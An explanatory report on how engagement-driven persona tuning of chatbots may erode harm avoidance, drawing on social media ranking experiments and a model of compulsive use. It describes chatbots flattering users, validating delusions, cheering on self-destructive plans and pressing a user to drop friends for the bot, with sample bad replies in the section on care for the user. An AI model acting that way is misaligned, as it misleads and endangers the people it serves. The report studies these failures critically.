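# Tuning chatbot personalities for engagement and its effect on harmful outputs

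## Engagement, persona tuning and the kinds of harm at issue

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language, and the company behind it has a lot of influence over what it is like to talk to. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude serve mainly as assistants. Meta, which owns Instagram and WhatsApp, also hosts AI characters that people talk to for company and amusement. Each has a recognisable manner that comes from *persona tuning*, which means training or instructing a model to have a certain tone and character, such as a warm, playful or supportive one.

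One reason to tune a persona is to increase *engagement*, or use of the product as measured by reactions, replies, time spent, session length and return visits. According to *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), the leading laboratories shape their assistants' characters partly to make them more engaging and relatable and partly to give them traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. But a personality people like coming back to may also flatter them or go along with their worst ideas. This became a public worry in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, then withdrew it within days. The question is whether pressure for engagement predictably weakens a model's *harm avoidance*, its tendency not to produce harmful outputs, and whether a company could measure the change before release.

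### How a chatbot gets its personality

Every such chatbot starts as a base model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It has no fixed style and will continue a sermon or a shopping list. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two main stages of training that follow.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal replies, written by people or by other models. If the examples are warm, the model learns to be warm. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies to a prompt instead of imitating ideal ones. Each reply gets a rating, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The rating usually combines signals for whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's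 behaviour.

No company can pay people to rate every reply that a model writes in training, so developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to score the replies and use its scores to train the chatbot. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard design, which Meta used for its AI characters. The reward model takes in the conversation so far and one reply, and outputs a single number. It learns from pairs of replies in which a person has picked the better one. If two replies score a and b, the implied probability that a person would pick the first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means about 73 percent, and a lead of two points means about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible.

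The reward model's scores are most reliable for replies similar to those in its training pairs. Nie and colleagues compare optimizing for these scores to climbing a landscape with a map sketched from a few surveyed points. Small steps are safe, but a long one may end where the map is wrong. *Over-optimization* means pushing a proxy score so far that the thing it stood for stops improving or gets worse. For example, if people picked the longer reply in many of the pairs, the reward model may learn to score length itself, and the chatbot trained on it becomes long-winded. Meta filtered its pairs for differences in length and number of emojis for this reason.

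Tuning for engagement can go wrong in two ways. The reward model's score can rise while engagement does not, which the company will soon notice because its usage figures disappoint. Engagement can also rise as intended while the user is worse off, and in that case the usage figures look excellent.

Some methods don't use a separate reward model. Maiya and colleagues wrote about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas (the humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter") and gave these statements to a large model as instructions. They then trained smaller models to favour the large model's in-character replies over their own plain ones. Afterwards, they had the smaller models write at length about their new characters and trained them on that writing.

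The last layer, the system prompt, involves no training. It is a set of instructions that the company puts in front of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. In a December 2025 post on user wellbeing, Anthropic names the system prompt and reinforcement learning as its two ways of shaping how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the character it wants its models to have, explains that businesses building on Claude can use a system prompt to assign it a persona of their own.

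Persona tuning can change how a chatbot talks without changing what it will and won't do. Maiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where to buy steroids. The original model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, answers that it can't help with that. The caring, sarcastic and poetic versions also decline, but the caring one gently suggests healthier approaches, the sarcastic one jokes about Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one uses the image of rivers carving stone. If persona tuning always changed only the chatbot's manner, there would be little to investigate.

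Askell and colleagues write that training a model to show even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its character. They suggest that a rule always to recommend professional help might teach a model to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that personality and safety boundaries often need different training techniques and go wrong in different ways, and concedes that training can inadvertently teach unwanted behaviour. *Drift* here means an unintended change in harm avoidance from one model version to the next. A single ChatGPT update often combines many small adjustments that OpenAI first tested one by one, so the combination could cause drift that no single test would have caught.

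### Where engagement gets in

Engagement can become a training goal through the people who compare replies. Meta's annotators either read finished conversations or chatted with a character themselves, and ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. A reward model trained on those rankings applies the same standard in every later training step, even though it wasn't trained on users' behaviour.

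It can also come from users directly. A *user-signal reward model* is trained to predict what users do, such as leaving a heart reaction or continuing to chat. Meta built several. One estimated the chance that the user would send another message within ten minutes, and others the chance of a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a written comment. After trying them in various roles, the company settled on two, the ones predicting continued chat and thumbs-up, to help choose which model replies should become training examples.

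The weight given to a signal such as thumbs-up ratings matters as much as its presence. Suppose a user shares a business plan, and the model drafts two replies, one that points out a flaw and one that praises the plan. In this invented example, the frank reply scores 0.8 out of 1 for accuracy and 0.4 for its chance of a thumbs-up, while the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy gets 80% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. If the two measures are weighted equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60, and training will produce more replies like it. A company can therefore make its model more flattering by changing a weight, even if nobody there decided in favour of flattery.

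A company that keeps engagement out of training can still select for it by releasing the version that users return to most. It can find that version with an *A/B test*, an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares what they do. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* calls this a standard industry practice. It reports that OpenAI narrowed many candidates down to the few with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tested those on some of its users. One stood out because people preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

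Which version wins a test depends on the measure, and Meta's week-long tests reported two. "Engagement breadth" was the share of periods in the test in which a user engaged at all, averaged over all users. "Engagement depth" was a user's total engagement over the week, averaged over those who engaged at all. Because both are averages, they are poorly suited to detecting harm to a *vulnerable user*, meaning a user who rewards harmful replies or is more easily hurt by them, because of distress, dependence or credulity. If one user in a thousand is vulnerable, whatever happens to them can change breadth by at most a thousandth. Depth has no upper limit, so a few people who talk to a character all night will raise it, and the increase will count in the new version's favour.

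Usage can also differ from *stated preference*, which is what people say they want when asked. Someone may keep a conversation going until two in the morning and say the next day that they would rather have slept. Askell and colleagues accept a user's reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection, and they want the model to be "engaging" only in the way that a trusted friend is. OpenAI likewise states an intention to optimize for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Meta's engineers, writing about characters meant for entertainment and social connection, state a goal of improving the breadth and depth of engagement. These stated aims do not settle what happens in training. OpenAI also looks at usage patterns in its A/B tests, and a figure that managers consult when choosing between versions has some influence on the choice, whatever the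 stated policy.

### Refusal and care for the user

Harm avoidance covers two tendencies that people often confuse. *Refusal* is declining a request that would help someone do harm. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, a user wants help building a spherical bomb and asks for its volume to work out how much explosive to buy. The model should decline, even though the formula is in any school textbook. More refusal is not always better, since OpenAI counts it as a mistake to decline when a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb but shows no sign of wanting to build one.

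*Care for the user* means not misleading, flattering, manipulating or endangering the person in the conversation. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. The user hasn't requested anything the chatbot could refuse. In a good reply, the chatbot takes an interest and asks about times when the newscasters said nothing related to the user's thoughts. In a bad one, it agrees that the match is uncanny and asks which channels do it most.

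Validating a delusion, as the bad reply does, is one of five harms that fall under care for the user. The most obvious is false or dangerous advice, such as telling a first-time chainsaw user to pick it up and start cutting, or naming the drug in a photograph of a pill bottle too blurred to read. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or praising the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. A mild example is admiring a haiku without mentioning that its syllable count is wrong. Anthropic adds that sycophantic models tend to abandon correct positions under pressure. Encouraging self-destructive acts is more serious. In OpenAI's example, a user feels closer to universal truths after two nights without sleep and wants a flight to Iceland tomorrow, and the harmful reply cheers the user on and lists cheap fares.

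The last of the five is pressure to stay. For example, when a user is thinking of dropping all their friends, the chatbot replies that people can let you down and that it might be easier to focus on "what you already have here with me". A chatbot can be warm without applying this pressure. When a user confesses romantic feelings, OpenAI's preferred reply is still kind and just avoids suggesting that the bond is exclusive.

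The two tendencies overlap when the person at risk is the one asking. A chatbot should refuse to list painless ways to die, but a refusal alone would also fail the user. OpenAI's example of an ideal answer also offers sympathy and the number of a crisis line. A test that checks only whether the chatbot withheld the methods would pass a reply that gave a suicidal person no support.

That is one reason to measure the two separately. Another is that companies have not always tested them with equal rigour. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that the safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on direct harms by a malicious user, though it also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects like suicide and health. The two also relate differently to engagement. A user whose delusion the chatbot confirms may well be delighted, give positive feedback and come back, whereas a user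 refused help with a bomb is likely to be annoyed.

### What "predictably" could mean

To call the effect of engagement pressure predictable is to make one of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that someone can name, before training begins, a kind of harm that will become more common. The claim fails if flattery rises in one engagement-tuned model and falls in the next for no reason that anyone could have given beforehand. Knowing the direction of the change is enough for a developer to choose which tests to run.

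A stronger claim is that harm increases with training pressure, which could mean the weight on a user signal or the length of training on it. Comparing one tuned model with one untuned model cannot establish this, because two points fit a straight line, a sudden jump and a curve that flattens out. Establishing it requires testing several levels of pressure with everything else held fixed. A developer could then use the resulting curve to set and defend a limit on pressure instead of guessing.

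The third claim is that the effect recurs across models and signals. Hearts, thumbs and return visits reward somewhat different things, so a finding about hearts on one version of Llama may not hold for other signals or other models. Evidence from one model and one signal can be enough for a company studying its own product, but not for a rule meant to bind a whole industry.

Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. Training on thumbs-up data might make every model more sycophantic, but doubling the amount of that data might not make any of them worse. Each claim also needs to be tested separately for refusal of harmful requests and for care for the user. A chatbot could become steadily more flattering while refusing requests for help making bombs as often as before, and a single safety score that averaged the two measures would hide most of the change.

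## Experiments on engagement ranking in social media feeds

Social media companies were tuning their products for engagement years before chatbots became popular, and researchers have since run large experiments on the effects. A platform such as Facebook or Twitter (now X) holds far more posts than anyone could read, so an algorithm chooses which ones each person sees first. *Engagement ranking* means ordering posts by how likely the user is to react to them. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's algorithm predicted how likely a user was to engage with each post in ten ways, such as replying, reposting or pausing on it for at least two minutes, and combined the predictions into a single score.

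A ranking algorithm can make a feed angrier only by choosing angrier posts from those people have already written. Researchers can therefore measure its influence by comparing the posts it chooses with those in a feed that ignores engagement, usually a chronological one that shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows.

### What engagement ranking selects

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about the opposing political side attract more engagement on Facebook and Twitter. The finding is correlational and doesn't show whether the algorithms promote such posts or people follow accounts that write them.

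*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts in their ranked feed and covered the page so they couldn't read the posts yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in one shuffled list. For each post, they judged which emotions the author was expressing, reported how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If the post was political, they also judged how partisan it was and whether it expressed hostility to the other side.

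Milli and colleagues give the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much posts in the chronological feed vary. Posts in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 SD more anger. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked post would be angrier than about 68% of chronological ones. Ranked posts were also 0.24 SD more partisan and 0.24 SD more hostile to the other side. Among political posts alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD. The researchers also asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, the same questions about the posts, and its answers showed a similar pattern, so the result doesn't depend on how partisan readers interpret the posts.

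Readers of the ranked feed reported a little more happiness (0.12 SD), but also more anger (0.27 SD), anxiety (0.12 SD) and sadness (0.09 SD). The researchers had expected the feed to leave people happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms keep the algorithms that bring users back. Ranked posts also made readers feel worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side.

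Users wanted ranked posts only slightly more than chronological ones (by 0.06 SD), and they wanted ranked political posts less than chronological ones (by 0.18 SD). Yet Twitter's own randomized tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

The audit covers a single moment on one platform, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It may also understate the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm indirectly shapes the chronological feed too. People follow accounts that the algorithm once showed them, and authors learn to write what it promotes. The researchers also had no control over Twitter's algorithm, so something in it other than the engagement predictions could have made the feed angrier.

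William Brady and colleagues dealt with that problem by building the algorithms themselves on Bluesky, a network whose open design lets outsiders do so. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the experiment. For eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans used one of three randomly assigned feeds. The engagement-ranked feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. A third feed gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic. It contained less outrage than the engagement-ranked feed, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more. Bluesky's users lean left, so the percentages may not carry over to other networks, but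 the effect of engagement ranking was in the same direction on Twitter.

The kind of engagement an algorithm rewards matters too. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. They then correlated the two on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Users' values correlated moderately, at 0.30, with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm was more likely to promote.

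Replies may explain why the algorithm promoted posts at odds with users' values. Participants tended to like and repost things that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlations were close to zero (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), presumably because people often reply to argue. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An algorithm with that weighting will count an argument as a sign of strong interest and show the user more to argue with. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation by changing the weights, and their engagement data came from only 149 people. In a repeat of the study, the algorithm still promoted posts at odds with Democrats' values, but the posts it promoted to Republicans fitted their values very slightly. If the explanation is right, two platforms that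 both optimize for engagement could produce quite different feeds, depending on whether they count likes or replies.

### Ranking by stated preference

An alternative is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues had asked every participant, for each of about twenty posts, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. To simulate this ranking, they scored a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, and built a new feed from each person's ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random.

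The simulated feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than Twitter's ranked feed, and readers' own feelings shifted the same way. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat's simulated feed would have fewer posts by Republicans and fewer insults aimed at Democrats, but about as many insults aimed at Republicans as before. People apparently dislike being the target of hostility more than they dislike hostility in general. The researchers detected no improvement over Twitter's feed in how people felt about either side.

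A small change avoided much of this problem. When two posts had the same score, the researchers chose the one without hostility to the other side instead of choosing at random. The resulting feed contained far less of that hostility, and it didn't show readers more posts from their own side.

These exploratory analyses used a very small pool of posts, half of which had already been selected by engagement ranking. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil posts from political opponents that people would be glad to read. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the audit doesn't show whether people would have spent less time on it. There is some reason to think that platforms could bear the commercial cost. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already predict users' survey answers and use them in ranking, and that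 doing so can improve user retention. The practical obstacle is that people click far more often than they answer surveys, so a platform has much less data on what users say they want than on what they do.

### Whether toxic posts hold people's attention

An angry post may attract engagement because it is angry or because it is about something people care about. To find out which, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues removed toxic posts from people's feeds and measured how their behaviour changed (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025).

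The researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For two weeks the extension only recorded what they did. Then, without notice, it hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. A classifier estimated the share of people who would find each text rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion, and the extension hid any text that scored above 0.3. This removed 7% of posts, comments and replies and cut the average toxicity of what the group saw by 73%.

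Engagement fell by 0.054 SD on an index that combined time spent, posts viewed, reactions, advertisements seen and similar measures. On Facebook, people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (9%) and saw 27% fewer advertisements. They offset this by spending 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media. Their own writing also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension did not change anything they wrote.

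Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate survey experiment to address the possibility that any interference with a feed optimized for engagement reduces engagement. They showed 4,120 people a few posts outside any platform's feed. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though reading them took time and was unpaid. To measure how unpleasant people found the posts, the researchers also asked how much money they would want for reading similar ones in future. People seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive. They wanted the same amount for a post with swearing as for a milder version, and found the one with swearing more entertaining.

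Clicks can rise whether or not the reader is worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give the example of a user who dislikes toxic posts but can't resist reading the comments under them. More toxicity would raise this person's engagement and lower their welfare.

The experiment is good evidence that toxicity itself increases engagement, at least among heavy desktop users. The effect is modest, though, and the experiment doesn't involve an algorithm learning to exploit it. The most detailed record of that happening comes from inside Facebook.

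### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would encourage people to interact more with friends and family and watch less professionally produced video. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the internal documents behind this change. Zuckerberg presented it as giving up time spent on the site to improve users' well-being. The documents show that the company was also worried for commercial reasons, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and nobody there quite knew why.

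Facebook's remedy was a measure called "meaningful social interactions". A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, with multipliers for how closely the people involved were connected. For example, before the multipliers, a photograph of a new baby with 200 likes would score 200 points, while a post about immigration with 20 likes and ten significant comments from people arguing would score 320.

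The change worked commercially as Facebook had hoped. Time on the site went down, as predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more trustworthy and meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. Company researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new formula favoured.

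People who wrote posts for Facebook adapted to its new algorithm. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to the company that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were the ones going viral and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers and had its own reasons to complain, but political parties in several countries told Facebook much the same thing. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new algorithm.

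Facebook's emoji reactions show how a single ranking weight can matter. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that in 2017 Facebook began to count each of its new reactions, including "love", "sad" and "angry", as five likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* fairly objects to that headline, since the weight applied to all of the new reactions and Facebook hadn't singled out anger. But in 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

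Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction to four likes in 2018, to one and a half in 2020, and to zero that September. After the last change, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. This seems to conflict with what Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found, but their intervention was much larger. Their extension hid 7% of everything people saw, whereas the angry reaction was the least used of Facebook's six emoji, with 429 million clicks a week against 63 billion likes. Facebook could apparently stop rewarding anger without losing much activity, even if removing all toxic content would have reduced it substantially.

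Engagement scores also undermined a safeguard. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, to push it down the feed. Most posts scored a few hundred, but there was no upper limit. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that some scored as high as a billion, which meant they could still appear at the top of the feed after their scores were halved.

Staff proposed several fixes, and executives weighed them against engagement. One was to reduce the algorithm's boost for posts predicted to attract comments and shares far down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that doing this for posts about politics and health limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When a team proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but, according to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, would not launch it "if there was a material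 tradeoff" with the interaction measure.

All this evidence comes from leaked documents that journalists selected, and much of it compares Facebook before and after a change without a control group. Parties and publishers may have blamed the algorithm for choices they would have made anyway. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. That is true, but he was answering a broader charge than the documents support. The documents are strong evidence that Facebook's own staff traced particular kinds of bad content to particular weights, but much weaker evidence that the weights made society more divided.

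### What a different feed does to the people who read it

Researchers who study that larger question often measure *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. A typical survey asks people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other 20 has a gap of 60.

Around the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which some consenting users got chronological feeds instead of the usual ranked ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarization and political attitudes didn't detectably change.

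Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed had less uncivil language on Facebook, but more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. One likely reason for the increase is that Facebook's ranking penalizes posts that the company judges harmful, and a chronological feed drops these penalties along with the engagement predictions. Switching off the whole algorithm is therefore a poor way to isolate the effect of optimizing for engagement.

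Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the ranked feed but pushed down content from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics. Among 23,377 participants, these like-minded sources supplied 54% of the content the control group saw and 36% of what the treated group saw. For three months, the treated group also saw less uncivil language and less content from sources that repeatedly post misinformation. None of eight attitudes measured after the election changed, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction.

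The Facebook result is narrower than "algorithms don't polarize". Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, so even a large change in those posts altered only a small part of the feed. Participants were also already using Facebook before the experiment. If a ranked feed changes people's minds mostly in their first months with it, removing it later may have no effect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited users of both feeds, assigned each person at random to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people finished the study. Recruiting users of both feeds let the researchers measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the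 effect of turning it off.

Turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. For example, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these views. Neither change affected people's party allegiance or affective polarization.

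Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organizations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, and those who later leave the ranked feed keep following these accounts. This could explain why the Meta experiments, which only removed ranking, found no effect.

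Another possible explanation is that people who choose the chronological feed may react differently to a ranked one. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, which on X takes a deliberate choice. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they couldn't adjust for traits like a wish to be in control. It is also unclear how much of the conservative shift came from ranking by engagement. The ranked feed did favour popular posts, with an average of about 13,200 likes per post against 2,800 in the chronological feed. But X's owner can build other preferences into the algorithm, and an experiment that uses the algorithm as it stands can't separate their effects from those of engagement.

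*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) avoided that difficulty by changing the position of only one kind of post. During the 2024 campaign, 1,256 users of X installed an extension that used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes and move them up or down the feed. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on the 100-point thermometer. This shows that hostile posts can quickly affect how people feel, but leaves open whether the shift lasts and how much of this hostility is in the feed because of engagement ranking.

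### Feeds that try to bring people together

*Bridging-based ranking* favours posts that people on both sides of a divide find worthwhile. If engagement ranking promotes hostility because hostility is engaging, bridging-based ranking should reduce hostility, though it might also reduce engagement somewhat. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this idea and some related ones, three of which they chose through a competition among researchers. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people randomly assigned to one of five rankings. Including a control group that kept the normal feeds, 9,386 people took part.

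| Ranking | How it changed the feed | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No significant change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | No significant change |
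| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | No significant change |
| Add News | Inserted news from reliable and politically varied outlets | −0.044 SD |

Stray and colleagues pooled all five rankings, as they had planned in advance, and found that polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between the two thermometer ratings narrowed by about 1.5 points. Americans' affective polarization has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, so this undoes roughly two and a half years of growth. The gap narrowed partly because people felt cooler towards their own party, as well as warmer towards the other. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for political opponents or support for political violence.

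The differences between rankings are hard to interpret, and they don't establish that toxic posts cause most of the polarization. Promoting constructive posts reduced polarization significantly only in the version that also demoted toxic ones, but the two versions' results weren't statistically distinguishable. The news ranking did as well without demoting any posts for toxicity.

People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The increase means that X's algorithm wasn't already maximizing the time people spent there, either because it was optimizing for something else or because it was optimizing for time badly. X therefore had room to become less divisive without losing users' attention. But Diverse Approval, the most literal bridging ranking, reduced time on X.

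The new feeds worsened an index of users' reported experiences on the platforms by 0.038 SD, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they note that news is often unpleasant and that these rankings replaced some political posts with posts from accounts users hadn't chosen to follow. The ranking that combined bridging with demoting toxic posts reduced polarization without a significant drop in reported experience. Add News reduced polarization by about as much, but it would have looked worse on an ordinary satisfaction survey. Asking users what they like therefore doesn't measure harm, though it is an improvement on counting clicks.

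This experiment ran for six months, much longer than most, and covered several platforms at once. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. Polarization was one of ten outcomes that the researchers had planned to examine, and the pooled result is significant only at the 5% level. However, all five estimates point in the same direction, and the pooled effect is similar in size to what Piccardi's team found on X.

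### Large effects on content, small effects on attitudes

Ranking changes feeds much more than it changes their readers. In the Twitter audit, anger in political posts rose by 0.75 SD. In the prosocial experiment, polarization fell by 0.027 SD. If polarization is normally distributed, the average person with a changed feed would be less polarized than about 51% of the control group. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one uses the variation among posts and the other the variation among people. But the pattern recurs within single experiments. On Bluesky, the engagement-ranked feed contained a lot of extra outrage and its users came to see more hostility between the parties, yet they didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. The review *Consensus or conflict?* likewise finds that redesigned recommendation systems change what people see more readily than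 they reduce polarization.

The results depend partly on what researchers measure. People's feelings about a political party develop over years of experience, and a few weeks of different posts add little. Less settled reactions do change. Twitter users felt worse about their opponents immediately after reading ranked posts, and X users changed their views on events in the news while their party allegiance stayed the same. An experiment that measured only polarization would have missed both changes.

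The experiments also change the feeds of only a few thousand people. The Polish party that turned negative did so because the ranking had changed for all of its potential readers at once. If engagement ranking makes politicians and publishers nastier, their posts reach the control group too, and comparing the two groups will miss the effect. The true influence on attitudes could therefore be larger than any of these studies found. It could also be small, since none of them measured it, and the burden of proof is on those who say it is large.

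The evidence is therefore an uneven guide to what optimizing for engagement will do. Engagement ranking made feeds angrier and more hostile on Twitter and Bluesky, and Facebook's own staff reached a similar conclusion about their feed. Most experiments that tested whether it also makes readers more polarized did not find that it does.

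## From ranking posts to training a chatbot's personality

A feed ranks posts other people wrote, while a chatbot writes its own replies. Evidence about feeds therefore applies to chatbots only if engagement pressure affects both similarly. The argument that it does has three premises: what people engage with differs from what they would endorse on reflection, training can produce replies that exploit the difference, and nothing else in training counteracts this.

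### When more use means less benefit

Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed favoured political posts that users said they didn't want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how this can happen even at a company that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the company to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. A host who judges only by how much the guest ate will refill the bowl in both cases.

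In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user consumes items one after another. The items are posts or videos, but they could also be a chatbot's replies. Two systems share control of the user. System 1 is impulsive, and after each item there is a probability p, called the content's "moreishness", that it continues to the next without considering whether to stop. System 2 is deliberate, and its interests count as the user's real ones. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q, called the content's "span", that it has not. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

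System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, it can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W for no return. This gives two formulas:

- average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. If the content isn't moreish (p = 0), the average session lasts 5 items and gives a benefit of 10. If the company raises p to 0.9, sessions lengthen to 14 items and the benefit falls to 1. If the company instead left p at zero and made the content interesting for longer, with q at about 0.93, sessions would also last 14 items, but the benefit would be 28. The company can't tell these two cases apart from session length alone. If p rises past about 0.91, the benefit becomes negative and the user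 stops visiting, so engagement rises with p up to that point and then falls to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the most beneficial, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item. Their example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. A chatbot that spreads a simple answer over ten messages would have the same fault. They also prove that if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement is nearly as good for users as maximizing their benefit. The first premise therefore depends on what kinds of reply a chatbot can produce.

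The model describes wasted time better than it describes deception. It assumes that users know what an average visit does for them and quit when visits aren't worth it. Someone who believes a chatbot's flattery lacks that protection. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. But it was well below average when users had acted against their own values or judgment, and many of those users expressed regret.

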